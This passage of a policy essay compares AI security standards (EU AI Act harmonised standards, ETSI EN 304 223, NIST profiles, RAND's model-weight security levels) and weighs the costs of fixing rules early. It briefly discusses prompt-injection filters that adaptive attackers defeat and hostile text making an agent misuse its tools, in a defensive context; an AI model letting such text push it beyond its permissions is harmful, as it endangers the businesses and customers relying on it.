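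By that measure, the AI standards are not slow. The quality management standard appeared 41 months after the request, compared with a present average of 72 months and a proposed average of 48. The original deadline was unusually short, giving CEN and CENELEC 23 months, less than a third of the present average, while the law itself was unfinished. If the proposed regulation had already been in force and the AI standards had taken 48 months, they would have arrived in May 2027, and the EU would still have had to postpone the high-risk duties.

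Some of the proposed methods could matter more for AI than the average does. The Commission wants clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and wider use of technical specifications from outside the official system. Other standards organisations could contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised. The Commission also wants companies to be able to use interim outputs to support their claims of conformity, so an AI company might get some legal benefit from a stable draft before the text is finished. The Parliament and Council still have to examine the proposal, so none of this is certain to be in force before December 2027.

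Reactions to the proposal depend partly on who is using the standards system. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, an organisation that promotes open technology, and criticises the existing rules for, among other faults, adapting poorly to fast-moving software. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the small-business association SMEunited objects that the proposal could reduce smaller firms' role in standards to supporting EU legislation. Small firms also have an interest in the many standards that are unrelated to any law.

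### Who gets to see the work

In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about how CEN and CENELEC were writing the AI standards. The group wanted the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents made public, and argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. It said that until then the public has no overriding right to the preparatory papers, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. On dominance, the Commission cited a survey of the AI committee in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

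That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a count of experts doesn't show who writes the text or attends every meeting. An "independent" may also be a consultant with industry clients, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in a letter about the inquiry that the EU's highest court had required access to approved harmonised standards but had not ruled on agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the European Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the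 substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and made several suggestions. She announced this request two days later (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

More openness does not have to mean longer delays. Publishing an agenda takes very little time, and the UK government published a breakdown of the responses to its draft code without holding up ETSI. Inviting more people to comment can slow the work, as NIST has found, because somebody has to deal with the comments. CEN and CENELEC strengthened the case for publishing minutes when they gave six drafts to a small group and allowed the formal vote to be skipped, because fewer people now see why the group chose one wording over another.

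### Whether several small documents arrive sooner

People who prefer partial frameworks can argue that a short document on one subject should appear sooner, because fewer people have to agree on fewer points. Their best example is NIST's reference work on attacks. A draft of its next edition, which covers agents, came out only 20 months after the previous edition.

NIST's overlays are evidence against the argument, because NIST had published an outline of only one of them 16 months after the concept paper. Each overlay is narrower than EN 304 223, but its writers draw on several other NIST documents and may have to wait for those documents or revise the overlay later.

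The AI Act standards offer evidence for both approaches. CEN and CENELEC divided the Commission's request into several documents, so they could publish the one on quality management without waiting for the one on security, prEN 18282. Providers can now start setting up their management procedures instead of waiting for a single large text. But CEN and CENELEC intend prEN 18282 to be used with the other harmonised standards, and a provider that wants a presumption of conformity for all its high-risk duties has to wait for the last standard it needs. In its review, the Commission also found problems in how the drafts fitted together, and such problems grow with the number of documents.

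Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is a rough comparison. It covers the security of products with digital elements, and the Commission asked for general standards, standards on handling vulnerabilities and separate standards for particular products. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, a draft amendment would move the deadline for the general and vulnerability standards from 30 August to 31 October 2026, and the deadline for the product standards from 30 October to 31 December. Dividing the work didn't keep it on schedule, though a two-month delay is short compared with the delays to the AI standards.

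A standard's size is a poor guide to how quickly it will be finished. EN 304 223 is much shorter than NIST's profile, which is only one part of a larger family. ETSI finished first with a short, general text that had no legal effect under the AI Act and didn't depend on any other AI document being ready. CEN and CENELEC had to write text exact enough for a law, and NIST's overlay writers had to fit their work to a large existing catalogue. These four timelines suggest, but don't prove, that a document arrives sooner when its writers need less from other people, whether or not it covers the whole lifecycle.

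### Working before the standards are ready

Suppose a European company sells an AI tool that screens CVs. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses in the AI Act, so the company has until 2 December 2027 to comply. It can legally do so without a harmonised standard by showing in its own documentation how it meets each requirement, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its interpretation is right.

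The company could adopt EN 304 223 now as its working baseline and use the draft of prEN 18282 to see what additional evidence it may need. The draft's sequence of steps should remain useful even if the details change. The company lists what it has to protect and the circumstances in which the tool runs, looks for weaknesses and threats, assesses the risks, chooses measures, tests them and records the results. The tests for poisoned training data are a sensible place to start, because fixing a problem may require retraining the model, which could take months.

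The company should be careful about how it refers to the draft, because CEN and CENELEC warn that the text may change without notice and that nobody may call it a European Standard. Instead of citing the draft, a customer's contract could require specific tests and set a date for reviewing them after the final version comes out. The company can also put off mapping its controls to the draft's clause numbers, since comments from the enquiry may lead to renumbering.

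Companies cannot rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead while the harmonised standards are delayed. The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management, because it uses a different concept of risk and has a different overall aim. A company that already has the certificate can reuse many of its records, but should compare them with the new quality management standard before relying on them. The Commission also said in February 2026 that it might issue guidance to cover the delay. It was not planning to write common specifications, its own substitute for a harmonised standard, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

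Companies that supply general-purpose models, such as the large language model behind a CV tool, have longer to wait for standards. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any for these models as of October 2026. The Commission refers the companies to a code of practice and presents it as a comparable way to comply, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

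In the United States, an organisation that uses SP 800-53 can already apply the controls in NIST's outline to its predictive systems. It should treat the priorities in the Cyber AI Profile as more provisional, because NIST is still deciding what to change. It still has to write its own limits for an agent, as the online shop did for refunds. It should record its reasons for them, so that whoever compares those limits with the eventual overlay knows which ones can safely change.

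## Whether one text can fit every sector and size of organisation

EN 304 223 applies the same text to a recruiter's CV tool, a hospital's chatbot and a chemical plant's control system. Standards writers have three ways to make one text fit such different users. They can word the rules generally enough for anyone to apply, write a common core that each sector adds to, or set levels of strictness and let each organisation work out which level applies to it. Documents often combine the three.

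### General wording

A generally worded standard states an aim, and each organisation works out what it means in its own case. The UK government's code applies to developers in any sector, including individuals, so a bank and a student with a laptop both have to decide which access controls are appropriate. The bank may need a dedicated team and a record of every change, while the student may need only a strong password and a second login step on the account that holds the model.

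This works quite well when users differ mainly in size, but less well when they differ in how much harm an attack could do. One example in the UK government's implementation guide is a chatbot built on another company's model. Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK government AI security guidance* lists who this example covers, which includes a large company answering customers, a small shop, a hospital giving health advice and a council explaining planning applications. The shop and the hospital have to notice for themselves that an attacker who makes the shop's chatbot give a wrong delivery date annoys a customer, while one who makes the hospital's chatbot give a wrong dose could kill a patient.

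*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND on protecting the most capable models from theft, notes that organisations that define their own security requirements can reach very different ideas of what good security is. RAND considers this reasonable where a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but a problem where its security matters to society more broadly. By that test, general wording suits the shop better than the hospital.

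### A common core with sector additions

American finance has the most developed sector-specific addition. In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which is published by the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations. More than 100 financial organisations took part in the work. The framework adapts existing federal guidelines, which American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes as generic and abstract enough to apply to any sector.

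KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains how the financial framework adds to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. KPMG, a consultancy, contributed to the financial framework and sells help with using it. NIST's framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), divided into categories and sub-categories. The financial framework keeps this structure and adds 230 control objectives, usually three to five under each sub-category. A companion guide gives five example controls for each objective, 1,150 in all, with examples of evidence that they work.

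For instance, under one of NIST's sub-categories, an organisation should understand, manage and document the legal requirements for its AI. Under the financial objective beneath it, the organisation should also monitor laws, contracts and sector rules, build them into its policies and operations, and keep checking that it complies. This is more useful to an engineer or a lawyer, but nothing in it is specific to banks. If many of the other objectives are similar, part of what finance has added is detail that every sector could use. The 230 objectives also cover subjects such as fairness, so only some of them concern AI security.

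The framework is voluntary, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) expects it to become an important reference in supervisors' examinations, supplier oversight and contract negotiations. A small company that sells chatbots to banks could therefore have to follow it. The framework also depends on NIST's sub-categories. If NIST's current revision merges or renumbers them, the Cyber Risk Institute will have to move the objectives attached to them.

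In factories, the additions include new rules as well as more detail. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes, such as a production line or a dam. The agencies state that familiar measures, including access control, auditing and encryption, still apply to AI in these settings. But they also advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", a rule that would be out of place in an office.

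They prefer the plant to send data out to the AI system instead of giving the system a permanent connection into the plant, so that an attacker who takes over the AI has no ready-made way in. They also want every process that uses AI to have a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control, and they want operators to keep the skills to use it. The UK government, by contrast, only recommends that organisations be able to restore an AI system to a known good state. That may be enough for a chatbot that can go offline for an hour, but operators still need to control a furnace while the AI is being restored.

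CISA and its partners say that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. They list ETSI's baseline, in the version that became EN 304 223, among the top technical standards. But they tell operators to evaluate whether such standards apply to their plants.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes additional guidance for one type of product, medical devices. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers how manufacturers should design and label devices and which security documents they should submit before selling them. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are non-binding, but a manufacturer that needs the FDA's permission to sell a device has a strong reason to follow them. The guidance isn't specific to AI, but Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations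 for AI/ML submissions* reports that the law firm has seen a dramatic increase in FDA questions about AI-related subjects such as data poisoning, even for devices whose only connection is a USB port.

The duty in EN 304 223 to provide security updates is harder to apply to medical devices. Retraining a diagnostic model to remove a weakness may also change which tumours it finds, so the manufacturer may need the FDA to review the new version before releasing it. A manufacturer can avoid some of this delay with a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the final guidance on these plans for AI to August 2025. ETSI lets each developer decide what counts as a major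 update, whereas a device manufacturer has to settle this with its regulator.

The FDA writes for manufacturers, though, so its guidance is little help to a hospital that builds a chatbot to answer questions about visiting hours. The hospital has to go back to the general text. Guidance for a sector can therefore cover one product thoroughly and leave out other systems used in the same organisation.

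### Too many modules

NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop* reports that participants at the April 2025 workshop discussed the need for separate profiles for industries such as healthcare, finance and energy. They also wanted less redundancy across frameworks. It is difficult to provide both, because each new profile repeats some of the core.

The UK government designed its codes on AI, software vendors and cyber governance as modules that a company can combine. In the 2024 consultation on the AI code, some respondents were confused by this approach and by the number of codes. The government classed this as a less common theme, meaning that fewer than 15% of those who commented raised it. Only 32 people commented on that question, so probably four at most raised it.

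Four people are weak evidence of widespread confusion, but the consultation may have missed others who were confused. It had 50 questions, and a shopkeeper who can't tell which code applies to the shop is unlikely to have answered them. Many of the responses came from trade or membership bodies, whose staff read such documents as part of their job.

One remedy is for someone to connect the modules for the reader. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre does some of this for government departments in *Secure AI Adoption* (2026). The document works through two cases, an AI assistant for office documents and a public chatbot, and an appendix maps ETSI's guidelines to CyFun, a general cybersecurity framework. A department can start with the case closest to its own.

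### Strictness set by risk

Levels let a single text set more requirements for some organisations than for others. In the financial framework, the level depends on how much an institution uses AI. A questionnaire on topics such as business impact, suppliers and data sensitivity places the institution in one of four stages. The first stage includes 21 of the 230 objectives, and the last includes all of them. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* says the framework is for institutions of varying size and complexity. A small bank gets a shorter list because it uses little AI, which is a better basis for reducing requirements than its size.

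This method is weakest when an organisation has one dangerous AI system and little other AI. Suppose a credit union's only AI is a model that blocks suspicious payments. KPMG puts autonomous decisions with sensitive data in the fourth stage, but isolated AI systems in the first two, so an honest employee could defend either answer. The credit union assesses itself and has an incentive to choose the lower stage, which could remove as many as 209 objectives from the list. A separate level for each system would avoid the problem but require more assessments.

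### Strictness set by the attacker

RAND bases its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) on who might attack. A system at a given level can probably stop a particular class of attacker from stealing a model's weights. An organisation at one level also has to do everything in the levels below. In the following table, the SL5 example comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force, and the others come from RAND.

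| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Least privilege; multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
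| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections |

To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. With the experts' help, it rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND placed each defence in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack it prevents. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably feasible only for the two most capable classes, so a company that worries only about criminals can leave out defences specific to those attacks. RAND also adjusted the levels for other factors, such as the need for several layers of protection.

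A laboratory and a government that agree on SL3 have a much clearer goal than if they had agreed on "appropriate" security. But RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The lists cover only theft, leaving out data poisoning and most prompt injection, so a laboratory could reach SL4 and still run a sabotaged model.

The evidence is also weakest for the most demanding levels. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals, but much less about states, many of whose attacks never become public. The ratings describe what attackers could do in 2024, and Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If amateurs can now do what only professionals could do then, the measures listed for SL1 no longer stop amateurs, and somebody has to update the list even though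 the definition of SL1 still makes sense.

Several groups have built on RAND's levels. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) refers developers to them for protecting model weights, alongside NIST's general catalogues. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5. The task force behind the draft standard wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though it says that being listed as a contributor doesn't imply endorsement.

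Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in isolated enclaves and physically limit how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take nearly 12 days, and the largest models take up terabytes. The limit would also hinder the laboratory, because staff would have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. That might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

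The draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, so it combines levels with a common core. But the catalogue has no direct equivalent for the draft's construction rules, so Thiergart and colleagues base them on US standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. This first version concentrates on work that takes a long time, such as constructing buildings and obtaining hardware, and leaves most ordinary controls to existing high-security baselines.

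RAND has since found that levels for one asset don't transfer easily to another, even inside the same laboratory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a separate set of five levels for research know-how. A rival could learn a valuable technique from a short conversation or a few lines of code, so limiting network speed would achieve little. These levels rely mainly on dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top levels, this could mean restrictions on travel, remote work and communication, which would be hard on researchers used to talking freely.

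### Six users

The following table shows how well EN 304 223 fits six users. Each has at least one requirement that it can apply as written and at least one that it can't.

| User | Carries over unchanged | Does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with a fraud model | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs | Delete data at retirement: the bank must keep some records for its regulators |
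| Hospital with an AI diagnostic device | Analyse threats to the system | Get an update whenever one is possible: the manufacturer may need a regulator's agreement first |
| Factory with an AI control system | Log system and user actions | Have a recovery plan for the AI: the plant must also run safely without it |
| Small firm buying a chatbot | Include AI security in staff training | Separate the development environment from the live system: the firm develops nothing |
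| Open-source developer | Publish hashes so that users can check the files | Protect the weights' confidentiality: anyone can download them |
| Laboratory guarding its weights | Control who can use and change the model | Choose "proportionate" protection: the laboratory first has to decide which attackers to stop |

The bank, the hospital and the factory all have problems late in the lifecycle, with updates, recovery or disposal. These are only six chosen cases, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that most organisations can restrict access in much the same way, while the right response to a failure depends on what the system was doing. This difference may also help explain why ETSI left so much of its maintenance phase as recommendations.

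A small firm mostly needs a shorter text. ASD's ACSC, Australia's cybersecurity centre, gives people who use AI tools four main actions: keep sensitive information out of the tools unless someone has approved it, check the results, learn how the tool uses and stores data, and follow the organisation's policies. The owner could start on these the same afternoon. They won't protect the firm from a careless supplier, but a longer document wouldn't either if the owner never finished reading it.

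Some rules are hard for open-source developers to follow because someone who publishes a model for anyone to download usually doesn't know who runs it and can't warn every user of a problem. The UK government accepts that some of its provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models. After the consultation, it narrowed a rule on informing users to cover updates but not the model's functions, because open-source developers would have struggled to follow the original version.

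RAND argues that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. This is true for secrecy, but tampering remains a risk because an attacker can still put a poisoned version on a download site under the original name. A published hash lets users detect the change. The developer of a public model can therefore ignore the rules on confidential weights but should take the rule on hashes more seriously than most companies do.

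### Why the payment-card standard worked

Schulman's model for a universal AI standard is PCI DSS, which the large card companies introduced in 2004 to replace their separate security programmes. Any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data has to follow it, from airlines to corner shops. It is a successful single standard in the sense that businesses in every sector use it, though this does not show that it has prevented breaches.

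The success of PCI DSS depended on conditions that mostly don't hold for AI. The standard protects one kind of data. A card number has the same form in a hotel as in a bookshop, and a thief can use it in the same way. A shop can also avoid most of the compliance work by letting a payment company handle the numbers. An AI system may need protection for its training data, weights, prompts and connections to other software, and their importance varies between users. A shop that rents its model still has security work to do, because an agent that issues refunds has to read the shop's orders.

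A few card networks also have great power over merchants, because a shop that loses access to them can't take most cards. The few companies that supply the most capable AI models are in a similar position and could make security a condition of use. But a customer who disliked the condition could switch to another supplier or download an open model, and no supplier could then enforce it.

Card networks impose their rules by contract on the banks that process payments, and those banks impose them on merchants. Penalties can be passed down in the same way. Banks and merchants also bear much of the cost of card fraud, so they have their own reasons to want the rules followed. AI suppliers have contracts with their customers too, but a model provider loses little when a customer's AI agent refunds the wrong person, so it has less reason to pay for checks on how thousands of shops set their refund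 limits.

Even under PCI DSS, organisations prove compliance in different ways. Merchants with millions of card transactions a year need a formal assessment, while smaller ones can usually complete a questionnaire, which is shorter for those that leave card data to a payment company. An AI standard could likewise apply the same basic rules to everyone and require stronger proof from organisations whose failures would do more harm.

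The conditions are most nearly met in narrower parts of AI. Banks already have supervisors who examine them and contracts that bind their suppliers, so the financial framework could become enforceable without becoming law. Laboratories guarding their model weights are few and have one main asset to protect. But they have no equivalent of a card network to impose a standard on them, and a theft would partly harm the public, so a government would probably have to enforce it. The comparison with payment cards therefore supports a standard for model weights better than it supports Schulman's universal one.

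## The risk of fixing rules before practice has settled

Premature standardisation means setting a rule before experience has shown which practice works. The more organisations have to follow the rule, the harder it is to correct a mistake in it. Suppose a standard required every company with a chatbot to install a particular kind of prompt filter, software that looks for malicious instructions in incoming text. Auditors would check for the filter, and suppliers would build products to pass the check. Companies would buy those products from a limited security budget, perhaps instead of restricting what the chatbot's tools can do. If attackers then learned to get round the filter, companies would still have to pay for it or fail their audits.

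### Ninety days for a password

Something similar happened with the rule that people must change their passwords regularly. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) gives two original reasons for it. A stolen list of passwords would probably be out of date by the time an attacker got it, and guessing a password by trying every combination would take longer than the password lasted. Security specialists often considered 90 days a reasonable compromise between safety and convenience.

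NIST recommended regular password changes in 2003. G DATA's *Changing passwords regularly damages security* (2020), a security company's blog post, reports that many later rules were based on that recommendation, and that William Burr, who wrote it, has since called it outdated and even harmful. NIST was spreading an existing practice. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter describe regular changes as a staple of computer security for over a quarter of a century, and report that nobody had measured in that time how well they kept attackers out.

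Zhang and colleagues measured this with the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university. Their program takes an old password and tries the small changes people tend to make, such as raising the last digit by one or replacing an "s" with a dollar sign. It tries the changes in an order the researchers worked out from other accounts. With unlimited guesses, it found the new password for 41% of accounts on average, in an expected time of under three seconds each. Against a login page, which allows only a few guesses, it succeeded for 17%.

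These results show that the rule often failed at its main purpose, which was to lock out someone who already had the old password. They don't show that it was useless, because the program failed on most accounts. Earlier researchers had also reported that frequent changes led people to write passwords down or choose simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable data from a system without the rule, so they couldn't test whether it led to simpler passwords.

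NIST dropped the advice in 2017, as Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes digital ID guidelines, eliminates changing of passwords* reports. The new text said that organisations "should not" require regular changes. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed this to "shall not", in a revision that took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments (NIST, 2025). NIST therefore took 14 years to withdraw the 2003 advice and another eight to prohibit the practice.

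Companies changed even more slowly. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security stopped recommending regular password changes in 2020, and Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed German companies before and after. In 2023, 45% of the 80 participants said their company still forced regular password changes. The true share may be higher, because the researchers recruited people through the office's newsletter, and its readers are probably better informed than most.

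Of the 36 participants who explained why their company kept the rule, 17 said it improved security. Five mentioned official requirements, four their chief executive or internal policy, and three their customers. One participant said their company was already abolishing the rule, but "the auditor still has to be convinced." A company can therefore have good reasons to follow a rule it knows is out of date.

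### Why people stay with a worse standard

Economists have studied the same problem in technology. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how the typewriter keyboard got its layout. After 1867, the inventor Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the letters by trial and error so that the metal bars carrying them would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and other inventors had already found ways to avoid the jams, so a better layout could still have become the standard.

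Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to the QWERTY keyboard. David gives three reasons why this made QWERTY the standard. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists already knew its layout. As more people learned QWERTY, using it became cheaper for everyone. And manufacturers could cheaply change their machines to suit typists, who could not easily unlearn the layout. Security rules have the same features. A control is more useful to a company if auditors know how to check it and suppliers sell products for it, and retraining auditors and suppliers is expensive.

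David illustrates the process with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one white ball, the chance of drawing red is 1/2. After one red draw it is 2/3, and after two it is 3/4, so the first few draws matter most. In a version where the leading colour's advantage grows without limit, one colour eventually fills almost the whole urn, but nobody can tell at the start which one. The first people to choose a security practice similarly influence everyone after them, although they know the least about how well it works.

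Even when a better standard is available, nobody may want to be the first to switch. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, show that early adopters bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else, which can keep users on the old standard, an effect they call excess inertia. For example, the first supplier to stop forcing password changes has to justify the decision to every customer and auditor, which later suppliers hardly have to do once the practice is common. They also describe the opposite risk, excess momentum, in which a group switches too readily because those who leave the old standard don't bear the harm to those left on it.

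The QWERTY story is disputed. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, names Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis as critics of its accuracy and relevance. They argue that if a standard were seriously worse than an alternative, someone could profit by organising the switch, so serious cases should be rare. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replies that switching can be expensive, and that a different choice at the start might have avoided some of the expense. The password rule gives both sides some support. Organisations began to abandon it, but only after years of forcing password changes that often did little good.

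David thinks governments should try to keep options open rather than pick the best technology. He would have them do this for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and use the time to find out more. But he accepts that waiting deprives people of whatever an early choice would have given them.

### When fixing a rule early pays

A simple calculation can compare the gains and losses from waiting for practice to settle. Suppose the wait would take T months, and a control brings a benefit of b a month if it is the right one. There is a probability q that the control is wrong, in which case it brings no benefit and undoing it causes a loss of c.

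If the control is right, fixing the rule now gains bT, the benefit that organisations would have missed by waiting. If it is wrong, fixing the rule now loses c. After T months, organisations have the right rule either way, so later months don't affect the comparison. Fixing the rule now therefore pays on average if

(1 − q)bT > qc

Moving the terms with q to the right gives bT > q(bT + c), and so

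q < bT/(bT + c)

For example, with b = 1, T = 18 and c = 30, the limit is 18/48, or 37.5%, so the rule is worth fixing now if the chance that it is wrong is below that. A longer wait strengthens the case for acting now because it raises the limit, which is 55% when T = 36 and 17% when T = 6.

As the password rule shows, organisations often keep a wrong rule long after someone has found the mistake, and this calculation leaves that out. If they kept it for another 36 months and missed a benefit of 1 in each month, the total loss would be 66 instead of 30, and the limit would fall to 0.21. But a wrong rule may do some good. If it brought half the benefit of the right one during the first 18 months, the limit would be 0.46. The calculation also assumes that practice will have settled by the end of the wait. If it might not have, waiting offers less benefit.

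### Which AI rules are ready

The numbers in the next table are also invented, and only show how the rule works for different kinds of control.

| Requirement | b | T | c | Limit for q | Guess at q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of AI assets | 1 | 18 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.05 | Fix now |
| Give each system only the permissions it needs | 1 | 18 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.05 | Fix now |
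| Log what the system does | 1 | 18 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Fix now |
| Install a particular kind of prompt filter | 0.5 | 18 | 30 | 0.23 | 0.60 | Wait |
| Use one named protocol for AI agents | 1 | 18 | 60 | 0.23 | 0.50 | Wait |

An inventory is a safe choice because a company can't protect a model it has forgotten about, whatever methods attackers use. If the standard asks for the wrong details, the company can easily change its register. Least privilege also doesn't require predicting the attack, since it limits what an attacker can do after getting in. If the permissions are too tight, the company can loosen them.

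Setting rules for logging now is slightly riskier because the details are less settled. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a May working session on the Cyber AI Profile, suggests logging prompts as well as an agent's actions, but ETSI's guide advises against keeping full prompts in most cases. A standard could require logs of actions now and leave prompts until later.

Agreement on the basic measures is also fairly wide. The same essay suggests inventories of the tools agents can reach, minimum permissions with time limits, and logs of approvals. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and researchers told NIST about securing agents. Their most common requests included an identity for each agent and a layer of ordinary software that enforces fixed rules on what an agent may do. The online shop's payment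 service is an example of such a layer, since it refuses refunds above a limit regardless of the model's output.

Recent research has generally found that defences against prompt injection that work well against known attacks fail much more often once attackers adapt to them. A prompt filter may still be worth having, and NIST suggests checking incoming text as one of several defences. But if a standard required one kind of filter, companies would have to keep paying for it after attackers had learned to defeat it. Doubling the filter's benefit in the table would raise the limit only to 0.375, well below the guess of 0.60.

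The main problem with agent protocols, the shared formats through which agents connect to tools and to one another, is that they are hard to change. Both ends of a connection have to use the same protocol, so a company can't correct a bad choice alone. A standard could instead specify what any protocol must achieve, such as letting a business check which agent is making a request and who is responsible for it.

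These conclusions depend on the guesses at q, and the people who know most about a product are often the ones selling it. Shared tests would help. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, while Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities. These requests suggest that organisations still lack a common way to compare defences, which is a reason to put q fairly high for any particular product.

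### What people asked of NIST

Participants in NIST's January 2026 workshop on its Cyber AI Profile asked for less specific guidelines because they feared detailed ones would go out of date. The final report, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026), lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes.

Their request for more examples involving agents could conflict with their other request, because agents are the part of AI security where practice is changing fastest. NIST can meet both requests by presenting the examples as illustrations, which it can replace without changing the outcomes that organisations are aiming for. But the password rule shows that readers can turn advice into a requirement.

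In May, NIST proposed three ways to add material on agents: a separate section, additions throughout the profile, or additions only to the outcomes that agents affect most. It preferred the last because that would keep the profile balanced between different kinds of AI. A separate section would probably be easier to replace when practice changes, but NIST thought organisations would find it harder to use alongside the rest of the profile.

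NIST may also remove the priority ranks from the profile. In an earlier *Discussion Essay* (2026), for a session in April, it explained that the ranks could make the document outdated, because today's AI priorities may soon be normal practice. It also noted that priorities differ between sectors, that the ranks could conflict with those in other profiles, and that commenters found them unclear. These are good arguments, but a small company with one security engineer would lose its most direct guidance on what to do first. NIST expects such companies to set their own priorities from the explanations that remain.

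### The price of waiting

While standards bodies wait, companies keep deploying AI systems, and attackers can exploit the ones with weak security. A large bank can write its own rules in the meantime, but a company of ten people may do nothing until someone gives it a list of requirements. Waiting therefore harms the companies with the least expertise most.

Outdated rules can also cause trouble. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases in which an authorised agent causes harm. An agency that relied on those definitions could fail to treat such a case as an incident, and its response team might hear about it late.

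Waiting may not keep options open, either. QWERTY became the standard keyboard layout through the separate choices of manufacturers, employers and typists, without a standards committee imposing it. More generally, standardisation can happen without anyone formally issuing a standard, according to an economic analysis published by NIST. If official bodies say nothing about agents, the default settings of a few large suppliers could become normal practice, and those suppliers may care more about convenience than security.

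Standards bodies therefore need to use the delay to reduce their uncertainty. In the illustration, shared tests that cut the wait from 18 months to six would lower the limit for q from 0.375 to 0.17, so waiting would become the better choice for many more controls. Without such work, standards writers could be just as uncertain after 18 months, and organisations would have gone unprotected without any benefit.

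### Rules that are easier to correct

Standards writers can describe the result they want and leave the method open, as Germany's current password rule does. Gerlitz and colleagues explain that the rule requires passwords to be hard to guess but not so complex that people can't reasonably use them. Separate hints suggest particular lengths and mixtures of characters. The German office can revise these hints without changing the rule, which is useful because the hints still include the character mixtures that NIST now advises against requiring.

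The equivalent for an AI agent would be a rule that hostile text must not be able to make the agent exceed its permissions. Such a rule should outlast one about filters, but it is harder to check. An auditor can see in minutes whether a company has installed a filter, but has to run tests to find out whether hostile text can make an agent misuse its tools, and a test that finds no weakness doesn't prove there is none.

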